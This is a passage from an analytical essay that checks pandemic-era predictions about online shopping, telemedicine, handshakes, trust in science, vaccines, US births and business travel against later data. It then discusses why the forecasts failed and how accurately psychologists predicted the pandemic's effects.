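If a company would lose $3 billion by being unprepared for a permanent jump in online shopping, and $1 billion by expanding for a jump that didn't last (both numbers are invented), it should expand whenever the chance of a permanent jump is above 25 percent. A chief executive who puts that chance at 30 percent should therefore hire, even though the jump probably won't last.

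"If there was a chance" is too loose a condition, though. With a probability of 5 percent, expanding makes sense only if being unprepared would cost more than 19 times as much as expanding unnecessarily. The formula also assumes only two options, but a company can usually expand in stages or hire people on temporary contracts while it waits for more data. A company that adds up its own costs may also leave out part of the harm layoffs do to the people who lose their jobs.

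There is also no probability from 2020 to check. Lütke explained his reasoning two years later, when he knew he had lost, which gave him an obvious reason to call a mistaken forecast a bet. His explanation may still be accurate. If it is, Shopify's hiring in 2020 showed only that Lütke thought a permanent change was possible and too important to miss, not that the company expected one.

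## Health care, hygiene and births

Telemedicine, or visits with a doctor or therapist by video or phone, had grown very little before the pandemic, while online shopping had been growing for twenty years. Patients rarely used telemedicine, partly because insurers often paid doctors less for it. Then, for a few weeks in 2020, it was the only practical way to see many doctors. The forecasts that followed covered how people would get care and behave around each other, whom they would trust, and whether they would have children.

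### Doctor's visits by video

Two contributors to Politico's March 2020 survey predicted more remote health care, though neither gave a number. One wrote that the pandemic "will shift the paradigm of where our healthcare delivery takes place," but said only that remote visits "could skyrocket." The other was bolder, writing that many meetings, classes and doctors' appointments "really could have been an email. And now they will be."

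In May 2020 McKinsey estimated that up to $250 billion of US health spending could shift to virtual care, about a fifth of what Medicare, Medicaid and private insurers paid for office, outpatient and home care. Like McKinsey's figures on remote work, this was an upper limit rather than a forecast.

In *Disparities in telemedicine use and payment policies in the United States*, Gage, Knight and colleagues (2025) analyzed medical records of 116 million outpatient consultations at 498 health systems. Telemedicine's share rose from under 0.05 percent in 2019 to 24.9 percent in April 2020, then fell to 4.0 percent by March 2023. *Temporal Trends and Sociodemographic Differences in Telemedicine Utilization, 2019–2024* reports a lower peak, 17 percent, and a slightly higher share from 2022 onward, 4 to 6 percent.

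*National Trends in Telehealth Utilization, 2020–2023* reports a share of 4.8 percent in 2023, based on a government household survey that covers all types of insurance. This agrees well with the other figures. The growth the survey shows since 2020 is probably not real, because its 2020 share is only 1.8 percent, while medical records show 8 to 13 percent for most of 2020.

| Share of outpatient visits held remotely | Before | 2020 | Later | Lasting share |
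|---|---|---|---|---|
| All care, 498 health systems | under 0.05% | 24.9% (April) | 4.0% (March 2023) | 16% |
| All care, monthly records | about 1% | 17% (April) | 4–6% (2022–2024) | 19–31% |
| Mental health care, traditional Medicare | 2.1% | 54.4% (March–December) | 42.9% (2021–2023) | 78% |

About one visit in 20 is now remote, up from hardly any before the pandemic, which is an abrupt but small change. Gage and colleagues point out that the 2023 level was still 80 times the pre-pandemic level, but the share is more useful because that multiple mostly reflects a starting point close to zero.

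McKinsey misjudged where the decline in telehealth would stop. Its *Telehealth* (2021), published that July, reported that use had "largely stabilized" at 13 to 17 percent of visits, more than two-thirds of what its analysts had thought could go virtual. Later figures are lower partly because the data differ, since McKinsey's peak was also higher, at over 32 percent. But McKinsey's plateau was about half its peak, while the later levels in the two sets of medical records are about a sixth and under a third of theirs. Many Americans had been vaccinated for only a few months when McKinsey called the new level stable.

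The estimate of a fifth of spending looks even further off. The American Medical Association calculated from claims that doctors billed an average of 3.7 percent of telemedicine-eligible spending as telemedicine in Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65. That share should be higher than one based on all outpatient care, because it counts only services that doctors could have provided remotely.

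### Therapy and everything else

The averages combine mental health care with the rest of medicine, though the two differ greatly. *Telehealth vs In-Person Outpatient Mental Health Service Use and Spending* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) studied 9.5 million people in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors for each service. Remote visits made up 2.1 percent of their mental health claims before the pandemic, 54.4 percent from March to December 2020 and 42.9 percent over the next three years.

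The resulting lasting share of 78 percent is probably too high, because the 2020 figure is a ten-month average rather than a peak, and the later average begins in January 2021, when few people had been able to get a vaccine. Still, the level held up well after that. Using 539 million Medicare visits, Lee, Chun and colleagues (2025) found in *The volume of outpatient office visits did not increase* that 43.8 percent of behavioral health visits were remote between January 2021 and June 2024. The share was 9.1 percent in a group of primary care and many other specialties, and 5.3 percent in fields such as eye care and orthopedic surgery.

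Other sources give different percentages but a similar gap between mental health and other care. In the records that Gage and colleagues used, 28.7 percent of mental health visits were remote in March 2023, against 3.9 percent of care for conditions other than mental health and substance use. HealthDay (2026) describes a research letter, based on a national survey for 2021 to 2023, that put the remote share at more than 45 percent for mental health and 3.3 percent for other conditions. FAIR Health's *Telehealth Trends from July to September 2025*, which has the most recent figures, reports that 62 percent of patients with a telemedicine claim in September 2025 had a mental health diagnosis.

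Therapy moved online and most other care returned to the clinic, probably because a therapist mainly talks and listens, while a doctor often has to examine, inject or take blood. Neither of the Politico contributors distinguished therapy from other care.

Remote visits also mostly replaced in-person visits. Lee and colleagues compared visits before and after 2020 in specialties that adopted telemedicine heavily and those that hardly did. Visits fell by 14 percent in the group that used telemedicine least and by 18 percent in behavioral health. If video calls had created extra appointments, visits should have held up better in the specialties that used them most. The researchers suggest that doctors' schedules were already full, so video calls took slots that office visits would have filled.

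### What Medicare pays for

Before 2020, Medicare paid for telemedicine only in limited circumstances, mostly when a rural patient took the call at a local clinic. In March 2020 it relaxed these limits and began paying doctors the same for remote visits as for in-person ones, a policy called payment parity. Most state Medicaid programs did the same, as did six of the seven major commercial insurers.

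Some states went further and required parity from all commercial insurers. To estimate how much payment matters, Gage and colleagues compared health systems in states that had required parity by April 2020 with those in states that never did, adjusting for stay-at-home orders and patient makeup. The telemedicine share was 6.6 percentage points higher in the parity states in the second quarter of 2020 and 2.5 points higher in early 2023. The 2.5-point difference is large compared with the national average of 4 percent. But the parity states also had more pandemic restrictions of other kinds, and the adjustment may not have fully removed their influence.

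Medicare paid for both online therapy and other online care from 2020 to 2024. Therapy stayed online, but patients went back to the clinic for most other care, so payment rules don't explain the difference.

Medicare's rules do make the future of telehealth less certain. The pandemic rules expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress restored them only until January 30, 2026, as part of the deal that ended a government shutdown, according to the American Medical Association's *New data details how telehealth use varies by physician specialty*. As of February, the agency that runs Medicare did not support permanent coverage outside mental health, HealthDay reported. One of the Politico contributors had predicted that COVID-19 would "sweep away many of the artificial barriers" to online services, such as Medicare billing, but more than five years later Congress was still suspending that barrier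 a few months at a time.

### Handshakes and masks

In April 2020 Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious-disease expert, told a Wall Street Journal podcast that he didn't think people should ever shake hands again, and that giving it up would also reduce flu. This was advice, so it can't be scored as right or wrong, although people often quote it as a failed prediction. The advice was probably sound as far as flu is concerned, but people didn't follow it.

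Politico's contributors made cautious forecasts about touch. One wrote that it "could become second nature to recoil from shaking hands," and that people might start to ask whether there was any good reason to do a thing in person. But the same contributor wrote without hedging that the awareness of danger "can never vanish completely for anyone who lived through this year." Nobody can test that claim, because a single nervous moment in a crowd would confirm it.

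Government statistics don't cover handshakes, so the evidence is much weaker than for doctor's visits. But people have visibly still been shaking hands at business meetings and in election campaigns since 2022. American leisure travelers have also filled planes beyond their 2019 level, which they would not have done if they still recoiled from strangers.

In April 2022 a federal judge struck down the rule requiring masks on US planes and trains. Passengers had worn them on board for more than a year, long enough to form a habit, but most stopped once they had a choice. Many took their masks off as soon as the crew announced the change, some in midair.

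Nicholas Christakis, a physician and sociologist at Yale who wrote a book on the lasting effects of the coronavirus, told the Boston broadcaster GBH in March 2025 that "we're going to return mostly to baseline." He said that individuals remember a plague while the country as a whole wants to forget it. His prediction fits hygiene fairly well, but remote work and therapy have not returned to baseline.

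### Trust in experts

Another Politico contributor expected the public's respect for expertise in public health to be "at least partially restored" for at least "the next 35 years." The contributor argued that people can doubt the science on tobacco or climate change for decades because the harm comes slowly, but anyone who doubted the science on an epidemic would see the results at once. A different contributor thought the crisis had already forced people to accept that expertise matters.

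Taken literally, the forecast runs to 2055, but so far it is failing. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of US adults with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 percent in April 2020 to 73 percent in the fall of 2023, then rose to 76 percent a year later. The question covers scientists in general rather than public-health experts, so it is an imperfect test, but the 11-point fall since 2020 suggests that confidence has not been restored.

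The premise was also doubtful. The figure was already 86 percent in early 2019, so the pandemic had little general distrust of scientists to reduce.

Vaccination rates also fell. About 95 percent of US kindergartners had both doses of the measles vaccine in the 2019–20 school year, and under 93 percent did in 2024–25, while the share with an exemption rose to a record. Some of the early decline came from appointments missed during lockdowns, but parents choose to seek exemptions. The contributor expected people to draw the same conclusion from the harm they saw, but Americans disagreed about how bad Covid-19 was and whether the measures against it had worked. Most of the loss of confidence was among Republicans.

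### The vaccine came early

Forecasts about the vaccine were too pessimistic. A Politico contributor who wanted the government to take over drug development cited "the 18-month window we now anticipate before widespread vaccine availability," which would have meant September 2021. Fauci and other officials also gave estimates of 12 to 18 months in spring 2020.

The US Food and Drug Administration authorized the first vaccine on December 11, 2020, about nine months after the forecast. All American adults became eligible in April 2021, after about 13 months. Measured by eligibility, the 18-month forecast of widespread availability was five months too long, and the lower end of the officials' range was about right. The vaccine is sometimes said to have taken half the time that experts had expected, but that compares the first doses with widespread availability.

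A forecast based on past vaccines would have been much less accurate than the experts' forecasts, because the fastest vaccine until then, for mumps in the 1960s, had taken about four years. Experts expected much faster progress than that but still slightly underestimated it. Companies ran stages of testing in parallel and began manufacturing before they had results, and the virus was spreading so widely that enough trial participants were soon infected to show whether the vaccines worked.

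The Politico contributor cited the 18 months as evidence that the private drug industry had failed and predicted that a government approach would replace it. Private companies made the vaccines, although governments paid for some of the development and ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance.

### How Kearney and Levine forecast a baby bust

One of the most thoroughly reasoned forecasts of 2020, about births, was also one of the least accurate. In Brookings' *Half a million fewer children?* (June 2020), the economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine wrote that the United States could have 300,000 to 500,000 fewer births the next year. They dismissed the popular joke that couples stuck at home would produce a baby boom, since the supposed booms after blizzards and blackouts tend to disappear when researchers check the numbers.

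Their starting point was that children cost money, so people who lose income, or fear losing it, have fewer children or wait. There is good evidence for this. Births in coal-mining areas rose and fell with earnings in the 1970s and 1980s, and births fell in places that lost jobs to Chinese imports. During the Great Recession, the US birth rate fell from 69.1 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 in 2007 to 63.0 in 2012, which meant about 400,000 fewer births a year.

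To put a number on the link, they compared states. In a simple comparison, each extra percentage point of unemployment went with a birth rate 1.4 percent lower. A fuller model for 2003 to 2018, which removed permanent differences between states and nationwide changes from year to year, gave 0.9 percent. They settled on roughly 1 percent fewer births per point and assumed that average unemployment would rise by 7 to 10 points. With 3.8 million births in 2019, that gives

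0.07 × 3.8 million = 266,000 fewer births

0.10 × 3.8 million = 380,000 fewer births

They then allowed for the disease itself, using the 1918 flu. In states with records from that time, the birth rate fell nine months after each wave of deaths, from about 24 to about 21 per 1,000 people, or 12.5 percent. The rate then returned to normal without rising above it, so the missing births were never made up. The war had kept the economic contraction in 1918 modest, which suggested that fear and illness were enough to reduce births.

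Kearney and Levine chose the final range by judgment rather than calculating it from these two estimates. A fall of 12.5 percent would by itself have meant 475,000 fewer births, but they added only about 34,000 to the low end and 120,000 to the high end. They had reason to discount the 1918 comparison, because that flu killed many people of childbearing age, while only 1 percent of the COVID-19 deaths reported by June 2020 were among people under 35.

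### What happened to births

The United States recorded 3,747,540 births in 2019, 3,613,647 in 2020 and 3,664,292 in 2021, according to CDC's *Births in the United States, 2021*. Births in 2021, the forecast year, were about 83,000 below 2019 but higher than in 2020. Kearney and Levine's forecast was off by at least 217,000, compared with 83,000 for a forecast of no change from 2019.

Births were already falling before the pandemic, so the predictions hold up even less well against the old trend. Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory (2026) report in *Births* that births fell by an average of 2 percent a year from 2015 through 2020. Without the 4 percent drop in 2020, the average was nearer 1.5 percent. If births had kept falling at that pace, there would have been about 3.64 million in 2021, slightly fewer than there were.

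Kearney and Levine (2022) later estimated, in *The US COVID-19 Baby Bust and Rebound*, that 97,000 births were missing between August 2020 and February 2021, followed by a rebound of 31,000 over the next seven months. Most of the missing births don't fit the forecast, because 56,000 of them would have been conceived before the pandemic. Only 41,000 would have been conceived in March, April or May of 2020, when couples could have reacted to it.

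Immigration explains some of the change in US births. In *The COVID-19 baby bump in the United States*, Bailey, Currie and Schwandt (2023) compared births to US-born and foreign-born mothers with each group's own trend from 2015 to 2019.

| Births compared with earlier trend | 2020 | 2021 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers born in the US | −31,000 | +71,000 | +40,000 |
| Mothers born abroad | −45,000 | −39,000 | −85,000 |

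Foreign-born mothers had 22 percent of US births in 2019 but accounted for about 60 percent of the shortfall in 2020. Births to women born in China had fallen by more than 40 percent by January 2021. Closed borders probably explain much of this, because they kept out women who would have given birth in the United States. As with New York's population, immigration mattered a great deal, and the forecast left it out.

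American-born women had more babies than expected in 2021 as a whole. The increase was largest for first births and for women under 25, and it was also strong among college graduates, who were more likely to keep their jobs and work from home. Births to American-born women were still low in January 2021, so the increase came later than jokes about a lockdown baby boom had suggested.

### Why the model failed

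Kearney and Levine's forecast was wrong partly because they expected a long recession with high unemployment. The unemployment rate instead fell from 14.7 percent in April 2020 to 6.9 percent in October and 3.9 percent by the end of 2021. They predicted a smaller drop in births in December 2020 because unemployment was falling, but they didn't reduce the figure enough. In March 2021 they still expected around 300,000 fewer births, according to Fortune (2021).

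Even a perfect unemployment forecast would not have made the birth predictions accurate. Bailey and colleagues put the actual unemployment rates into a similar model, based on the four previous recessions, and it predicted 199,000 fewer births in 2021 than the earlier trend. The actual number was above the trend, so the earlier link between unemployment and births did not hold in this recession.

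The best explanation is that unemployment had been a proxy for lost income, and in 2020 many people lost their jobs without losing income. Congress passed $2 trillion in relief in March, including checks of $1,200 and an extra $600 a week for people out of work. Many low-paid workers received more in benefits than they had earned, and poverty fell in the first months after the law passed. Relief had not offset lost wages on this scale in earlier recessions, so a model fitted to them couldn't include the effect.

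Kearney and Levine defend the underlying theory, with some justification. Births fell more in states where unemployment rose more and in states with more COVID-19 cases, and they recovered more strongly where the job market did. But the theory could be right about which states would see bigger drops and still be badly wrong about the national total, because federal checks went to people in every state at once.

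The Great Recession may also have been a poor guide. The birth rate has fallen by 23 percent since 2007, and it kept falling in the years when unemployment was low, so some of the decline from 2007 to 2012 probably had causes other than the recession. The state comparison accounts for this, but the figure of 400,000 missing births doesn't.

In an essay for *Time*, Kearney and Levine described what followed as a bust, a boom and then a return to the long downward trend. The birth rate fell another 1 percent in 2025 to a record low, according to NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026). The number of births has fallen less than the rate because there are now more women of childbearing age. There were 3.61 million births in 2025, about 141,000 fewer than in 2019. If births had kept declining at their pre-pandemic pace, the drop would have been more than 300,000.

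## What the errors had in common

Bill Gates on business travel, Tobi Lütke of Shopify on online shopping and James Altucher on New York all expected people to go on living as they did in 2020. This is overextrapolation, or treating the level or speed of change seen during a shock as permanent. Gates is the clearest example, because he predicted a permanent fall in business travel about as large as the one in 2020.

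Other forecasters made different mistakes. Kearney and Levine predicted a baby bust because they relied too much on what had happened in earlier recessions. The forecasts of home working and vaccines were too cautious.

### The five areas side by side

Telemedicine has two rows in the table because therapy and the rest of medicine diverged. New York's population fits awkwardly because its starting point is the April 2020 census and the population didn't reach its low until July 2022.

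| Measure | 2019 | 2020 peak or low | Prediction | Latest | Against the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. workdays worked at home | 7.2% | 61.5% | Employers' plans: 20%; Gates: over 35% | 26% (2026) | Far above 8–10.5% |
| New York City population | 8.80 million | 8.36 million | Altucher: dead forever; Sachs: recovery | 8.585 million (2025) | Below 9.1 million |
| U.S. business trips (2019 = 100) | 100 | 39 | Gates: under 50 | 95 (2025) | Somewhat below 105 |
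| Online share of U.S. retail sales | 11.2% | 16.3% | Lütke: 5 or 10 years ahead for good | 17.1% (2026) | Unclear; trends give 14.9–20.6% |
| Remote share of outpatient visits | under 0.05% | 24.9% | McKinsey, in 2021: stable at 13–17% | 4.0% (2023) | Above, from almost nothing |
| Remote share of mental health visits, Medicare | 2.1% | 54.4% | No separate forecast | 42.9% (2021–2023) | Far above |

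The lasting share ran from 8 percent for business trips to 78 percent for therapy. There was no typical amount by which changes faded.

### Three simple rules

A forecaster in 2020 who knew nothing about offices, airlines or medicine could have made a prediction in each area by assuming that the 2020 level would last. This is the purest form of overextrapolation. A second forecaster could have assumed that the old trend would resume as if nothing had happened, and a third that the result would land between the two. The third would have been right in nearly every row, but "somewhere between 8 and 61 percent" doesn't help a company decide how much office space to rent. Predicting the exact midpoint would make the forecast specific enough to test.

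| Size of the miss | 2020 level lasts | Old trend resumes | Halfway between | Smallest miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home working (points) | 35.5 | 15.5–18 | 9–10 | Halfway |
| New York population (millions) | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.15 | Halfway |
| U.S. business trips (2019 = 100) | 56 | 10 | 23 | Old trend |
| Online shopping (points) | 0.8 | 0.4–3.5 | 0.6–1.5 | Unclear |
| Remote visits, all care (points) | 21 | 4 | 8.5 | Old trend |
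| Remote visits, mental health (points) | 11.5 | 41 | 15 | 2020 level |

Assuming that 2020 levels would last produced by far the largest errors for home working, business trips and medicine as a whole. The assumption was more accurate than both alternatives for therapy, and it came within a percentage point for online shopping. The online shopping result was partly luck, because the share stayed below its 2020 peak for five years before ordinary growth brought it back. Lütke had also expected more than a constant share, since a business that stays five years ahead of the trend keeps growing. If online shopping had kept its spring 2020 lead in percentage points, its share would now be between 20 and 25 percent.

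The halfway forecast was never the least accurate, because a point midway between two forecasts can't be further from the truth than both of them. A forecaster can therefore avoid the worst error by choosing the midpoint, without understanding the subject.

Six rows from five areas are too few to establish a general rule, and small choices change the verdicts. For business travel, the old trend is the most accurate forecast if one counts American trips. If one counts world spending after inflation, which was 12 to 14 percent below 2019 in 2025, the halfway forecast does about as well as a return to the 2019 level. The verdict also depends on when one checks. Companies around the world spent $697 billion on business travel in 2021, according to Fortune (2023). That was still 51 percent below 2019, so a reviewer who judged Gates's forecast that December would have called it right. A year later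 the gap was 28 percent.

The areas also affect one another, since working from home partly determined what happened to cities and business travel. People made bold predictions about these areas because something dramatic had happened in them. Few people wrote essays in 2020 about the parts of life that barely changed, where extending the old trend would easily have given the better forecast.

### How people forecast from the latest number

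Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023) found the same habit in a controlled experiment, reported in *Overreaction in Expectations*. They asked participants to forecast series of numbers generated by a fixed random process. Because the researchers knew the process, they could measure how far each forecast strayed from the best possible one. Participants gave too much weight to the latest number. They did so more when the series tended to return quickly to its average, and more when they had to forecast further ahead.

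A simplified calculation shows why both conditions do so much damage. If a quantity jumps by D and a share r of the remaining jump survives each year, the best forecast of what is left after h years is

D × r^h

If the jump shrinks by half each year, about 3 percent of it is left after five years. Someone who thinks it shrinks by only 20 percent a year will expect 33 percent to be left, about ten times too much. After one year, the same person would expect 80 percent instead of 50, which is a much smaller error.

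Many of the 2020 forecasters were looking five years or more ahead, at behavior that lockdown was sustaining. But the experiment can't show that they were foolish, because its participants faced a process that never changed. In 2020 the question was whether the process had changed, and for therapy it had. There is also no agreed explanation of why people overreact. In a 2021 draft, Afrouzi and colleagues reported that the models economists commonly use for expectations do not easily explain the pattern.

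### Flying after September 2001

Airlines had already lived through a shock that people expected to be permanent. Right after the September 11 attacks, it seemed that "demand for air travel had evaporated for ever," according to Aviation Strategy's *Global demand outlook* (October 2001). By then the trade publication thought this unlikely, and guessed that the impact would be about twice that of the 1991 Gulf War.

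Ito and Lee (2003), in *Assessing the Impact of the September 11 Terrorist Attacks*, measured how much of the attacks' effect on U.S. domestic air travel remained two years later. They used monthly traffic data since 1986 and controlled for the season, the unemployment rate and the size of the labor force. They estimated that the attacks caused a drop in demand of more than 30 percent that faded over time, and a lasting drop of 7.4 percent. The lasting drop accounted for over 90 percent of the industry's remaining weakness by late 2003.

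They attributed one effect to panic, which passed, and the other to tighter security, which made flying slower for everyone. The losses by distance support this. Between the year to June 2001 and the year to June 2003, passenger numbers fell by 26 percent on trips under 250 miles, which people can drive instead, and by 1 percent on trips over 2,500 miles. The weak economy probably caused part of the drop on short trips, since many of those passengers travel for business, but after the Gulf War passenger numbers on the same short trips had fallen by only 10.5 percent.

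IATA's *The Impact of the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks* (2006), a briefing by the airlines' association, called the 7.4 percent loss permanent even though a strong economy was filling planes again. It measured the loss against the traffic expected without the attacks, just as comparisons with the pre-pandemic trend do. The size of the loss is disputed. The briefing cites another study that put it at 12.8 to 16 percent of U.S. domestic travel, while *Effects of Large-Scale Violent Events*, which covers 443 airlines worldwide, found only a small effect on the industry as a whole.

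On Ito and Lee's figures, up to a quarter of the 2001 shock lasted. That precedent was available in 2020 and would have served forecasters quite well. If a quarter of each 2020 change had lasted, Americans would now work about 21 percent of days at home (the figure is 26) and hold about 6 percent of medical visits remotely (it was 4 in 2023). World spending on business travel would be 13 or 14 percent below 2019, which is almost exactly the actual drop after adjusting for inflation. But only 15 percent of therapy visits would be remote, and the real figure is 43. This is weak support for a "quarter rule," because the rule rests on one terrorist attack and rules picked after seeing the results usually look good.

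### Jumps that stayed

Shocks don't always fade. Home working rose sharply and stayed high, and a separate government survey shows the same pattern. Axios' *Remote work continues to thrive* (2026) reports that 24 percent of workers did some or all of their work at home in 2019 and 34 percent in 2022, and that the share has been fairly steady since. The rise looks smaller than in the survey by Barrero, Bloom and Davis because the government survey also counts people who do only part of a day's work at home.

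Barrero and colleagues equate the increase in working from home since 2019 with almost 40 years of earlier growth. As with online shopping, the number of years depends on how the trend is calculated. If the work-from-home rate had kept growing by the same percentage each year as it did from 1965 to 2019, it would have taken about 24 years to reach 26 percent. If it had kept adding the same number of percentage points each year, it would have taken about 150. Working from home is decades ahead of its trend by all three estimates, whereas online shopping is between three years ahead and two years behind.

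Surveys of employers' plans in 2020 and early 2021 put the lasting rate four to six points too low. Vaccines also came sooner than forecast. In Property Chronicle's *How did my 2020 forecasts work out* (2024), the property researcher Yolande Barnes puts vaccines first among her mistakes because she underestimated how quickly science could end the lockdowns. She counts home working as her best call, although the sentence she quotes, "I'm glad I don't have to be in the office often," describes her own feelings more than the property market.

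Barnes also argues that forecasts based only on past data and established relationships are bad at spotting turning points. The baby bust supports her argument, because Kearney and Levine's careful model of earlier recessions did worse than a forecast of no change. Business travel is evidence against it, because Oxford Economics looked at two earlier crises and came much closer than Gates, who had imagined a permanently changed world.

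### Why some changes lasted

One explanation for much of this is that people kept changes they had already wanted and dropped those that lockdown had forced on them. Stigma, rules or the need for others to change too had made the wanted changes hard to make alone.

Home working fits the pattern best. It had been possible for years before the pandemic. Tools like Zoom and Slack did not exist in 2000 but were available by 2020, and the share of American adults with broadband at home had risen from zero to more than 70 percent by 2018. Barrero and colleagues argue that the shift did not come sooner and more gradually because a firm could not learn much by trying it alone while its suppliers and customers were still in their offices. In a later version of *Why Working from Home Will Stick*, they estimate that the forced experiment of the pandemic can account for over 90 percent of the rise, and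 that going back to the old arrangements would cut output per hour, counting commuting time, by 3.5 percent. Both figures come from a model based on workers' survey answers, so their accuracy depends on those answers.

Many workers did not know that home working would suit them until they had to try it. Forced experiments usually change behaviour less than this one did. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, studied a strike on the London Underground in February 2014 that made many commuters find another route to work. They concluded that a significant fraction had not been taking their best route. Only about one commuter in 20 kept the new route after the strike, according to *The upside of London Tube strikes*, their summary for a magazine. The rest went back to their old routes, much as patients gave up most video appointments.

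The clearest test is in medicine, where the same payment barrier fell for therapy and many other kinds of care, but only therapy stayed largely online. Removing the barrier was not enough, because patients and doctors also had to find online care good enough to keep.

Business trips fit the explanation moderately well. A salesperson who would rather stay at home still has to fly if a competitor does. In 2020 neither could, but once flights resumed, the pressure returned and so did most of the trips. For online shopping, the explanation predicts little lasting change, because no stigma or rule stopped anyone from buying things online before 2020. The data are too ambiguous to show whether that is right.

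New York's population fits the pattern badly. The households that moved to the suburbs do match it, since hybrid work freed them from a daily commute. But the city regained residents mainly through immigration, which had nothing to do with which lockdown habits New Yorkers liked. Airport security after September 2001 also fits badly, because a forced change can evidently last as long as someone keeps enforcing it. Travelers hadn't wanted slower security lines, but the lines lasted because the government kept the rules. Masks on planes mostly disappeared when the mask rule ended.

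The explanation can also be circular, because it is easy to say afterwards that people wanted whatever they kept. It needs evidence of what people wanted from before the outcome was known. Such evidence exists for home working, since workers told Barrero and colleagues during the pandemic that they wanted far more of it than their employers were planning. For therapy, none of the forecasters in the 2020 collections said that patients would prefer video for one kind of care and not for another. The explanation fits the results well, but few people could have used it to predict them.

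### Other reasons the forecasts failed

Some forecasters probably went wrong by generalizing from what they saw around them. In March 2020 Nicholas Bloom thought that working beside one's children, in unsuitable rooms and with no days in the office, would create a "productivity disaster," according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Gates drew the opposite conclusion that spring because he liked his new routine. Bloom and his colleagues began a monthly survey that May to test his idea, and most workers reported that home working had gone better than they expected. Bloom later forecast the home-working rate well because he had asked thousands of people instead of relying on his own impressions.

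Incentives are a less convincing explanation. A headline saying that New York is dead forever attracts more readers than one predicting a partial recovery, and consultants who sell digital projects gain when clients believe that ten years of change happened in three months. But Lütke and Mark Zuckerberg bet their companies' money on their forecasts and lost a lot of it, which is hard to explain as showmanship. Forecasters with a stake in the outcome can also be right. The airlines' association wanted passengers back, and its July 2020 forecast of when air traffic would recover was correct.

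Editors also chose whom to quote, and their headlines often went further than the essays beneath them. These choices make the published predictions look less accurate than what people believed at the time, but they can't explain errors that editors had no part in, such as Shopify's hiring.

A forecast can also fail because people act on it. Kearney and Levine's warning of a baby bust could not have raised births by pushing Congress to send out checks, because Congress passed the main relief law in March 2020 and they published in June. Self-defeating forecasts were probably more common for infections, where a frightening projection could lead people to stay home.

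Employers' plans may have had an advantage as predictions because employers would help decide the outcome. The managers who told the Atlanta Fed how many days their staff would work at home had a say in that decision, as did the employers whose plans workers reported to Barrero and colleagues. Gates had no say in how often other companies' staff would fly, and Altucher had none in where New Yorkers would live. But managers can also change their minds, as those at JPMorgan Chase did.

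## Whether experts and famous forecasters did better

Experts made some of the worst forecasts of 2020 and some of the best. Kearney and Levine, who are experts on births, were badly wrong about them, while Barrero, Bloom and Davis, who are experts on home working, came close. Cases like these can't show whether expertise helps in general, but several groups of researchers asked experts and the public the same questions that spring and later checked the answers.

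It helps to consider a forecaster's reputation, knowledge of the subject, and method separately. Bill Gates had as strong a reputation as anyone in 2020, but he had no special knowledge of why companies send people on trips, and he seems to have based his forecast about business travel on his own schedule.

### What psychologists told the press

In *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*, Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023) first searched 1.8 million newspaper and magazine texts about the pandemic, from 20 English-speaking countries, for interviews with academic psychologists between March 15 and May 15, 2020. They found 169 articles in which 213 scientists made 719 judgments about the pandemic's effects. Most described what was already happening, but 28 percent were predictions.

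In 27 percent of cases the scientists were speaking outside their own field, and in 47 percent they gave no justification. Those who gave a reason mentioned research only 21 percent of the time and usually pointed to something in the news, such as people hoarding toilet paper. Journalists might have cut the references to research, so the researchers looked separately at opinion pieces that psychologists had written themselves. These psychologists gave reasons more often but were no more likely to cite research.

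Hutcherson and colleagues surveyed 717 scientists, about 80 percent of them psychologists, rather than scoring the 719 statements. They asked how much various features of American life would change over the next six months, year and two years. The first 401 scientists answered in early April 2020 and the other 316 around the start of May, when 394 Americans from a nationally representative panel answered the same questions. Reliable data later became available for ten of the features at six months and for five at one year.

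The scientists predicted the direction of change correctly 50.5 percent of the time at six months, almost exactly what guessing would give, and 35.1 percent of the time at a year. The public did about as well. The researchers calculated that the answers were 95 times as likely if the two groups were equally accurate as if they differed.

| Scientists who got the direction right | After six months | After a year |
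|---|---|---|
| Depression | 89% | 9% |
| Political polarization | 73% | – |
| Trust in other people | 61% | – |
| Charitable giving | 59% | 38% |
| Violent crime | 54% | 65% |
| Birth rate | – | 54% |
| Traditional values | 50% | – |
| Concern about climate change | 42% | – |
| Individualism | 35% | – |
| Loneliness | 17% | 21% |
| Life satisfaction | 13% | – |

Depression was the scientists' best topic at the earlier date and their worst at the later one, which accounts for most of the fall in their average. Across the four topics scored at both dates, the average fell from 55 to 33 percent. Without depression, it fell only from 43 to 41 percent.

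The 50.5 percent figure is less precise than it looks because the scientists mostly agreed with each other and were all predicting the same ten outcomes. The researchers' margin of error, 49.0 to 51.7 percent, is narrow because they had more than 700 forecasters. In the extreme case where the scientists agreed on everything and had a 60 percent chance of being right on each topic, they would still get five or fewer of the ten right about 37 percent of the time. The survey is therefore stronger evidence against great skill than against slight skill. The comparison with the public is more reliable because both groups predicted the same ten outcomes.

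Most scientists expected life satisfaction to fall from its level in April 2020, when much of the country was already in lockdown, but it didn't. They had judged the next six months by how fast the shock came. Scientists and the public both tended to be too pessimistic.

In the fall of 2020 Hutcherson and colleagues asked 270 scientists and 411 Americans how the same things had changed over the previous six months. The scientists got the direction right 51.9 percent of the time, so they were hardly better at describing the recent past than at predicting it. The survey also counts against the idea that the forecasts failed because governments heeded the warnings. If that were the reason, people looking back should have noticed the improvement, but on depression and well-being their estimates were generally further off than the forecasts.

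Scientists who said they had expertise in a topic were no more accurate on it, and professors were no more accurate than graduate students. More confident people were more likely to predict the direction of a change correctly, but they also overestimated its size by more, much as Gates did with office days.

The public has a higher opinion of psychologists' foresight. In March 2021 the researchers asked 203 Americans how accurately ten groups would predict the pandemic's effects on things like depression and violence. Respondents rated psychologists near the top, alongside public health scientists and well ahead of economists, and rated politicians below the average American.

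The survey was limited to a few topics, and the scientists, who came from 39 countries, were predicting American trends, probably by intuition in most cases. Igor Grossmann, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the survey did not examine how well scientists forecast when they work in groups or use formal models of past data, as many of them normally do.

### A tournament with data

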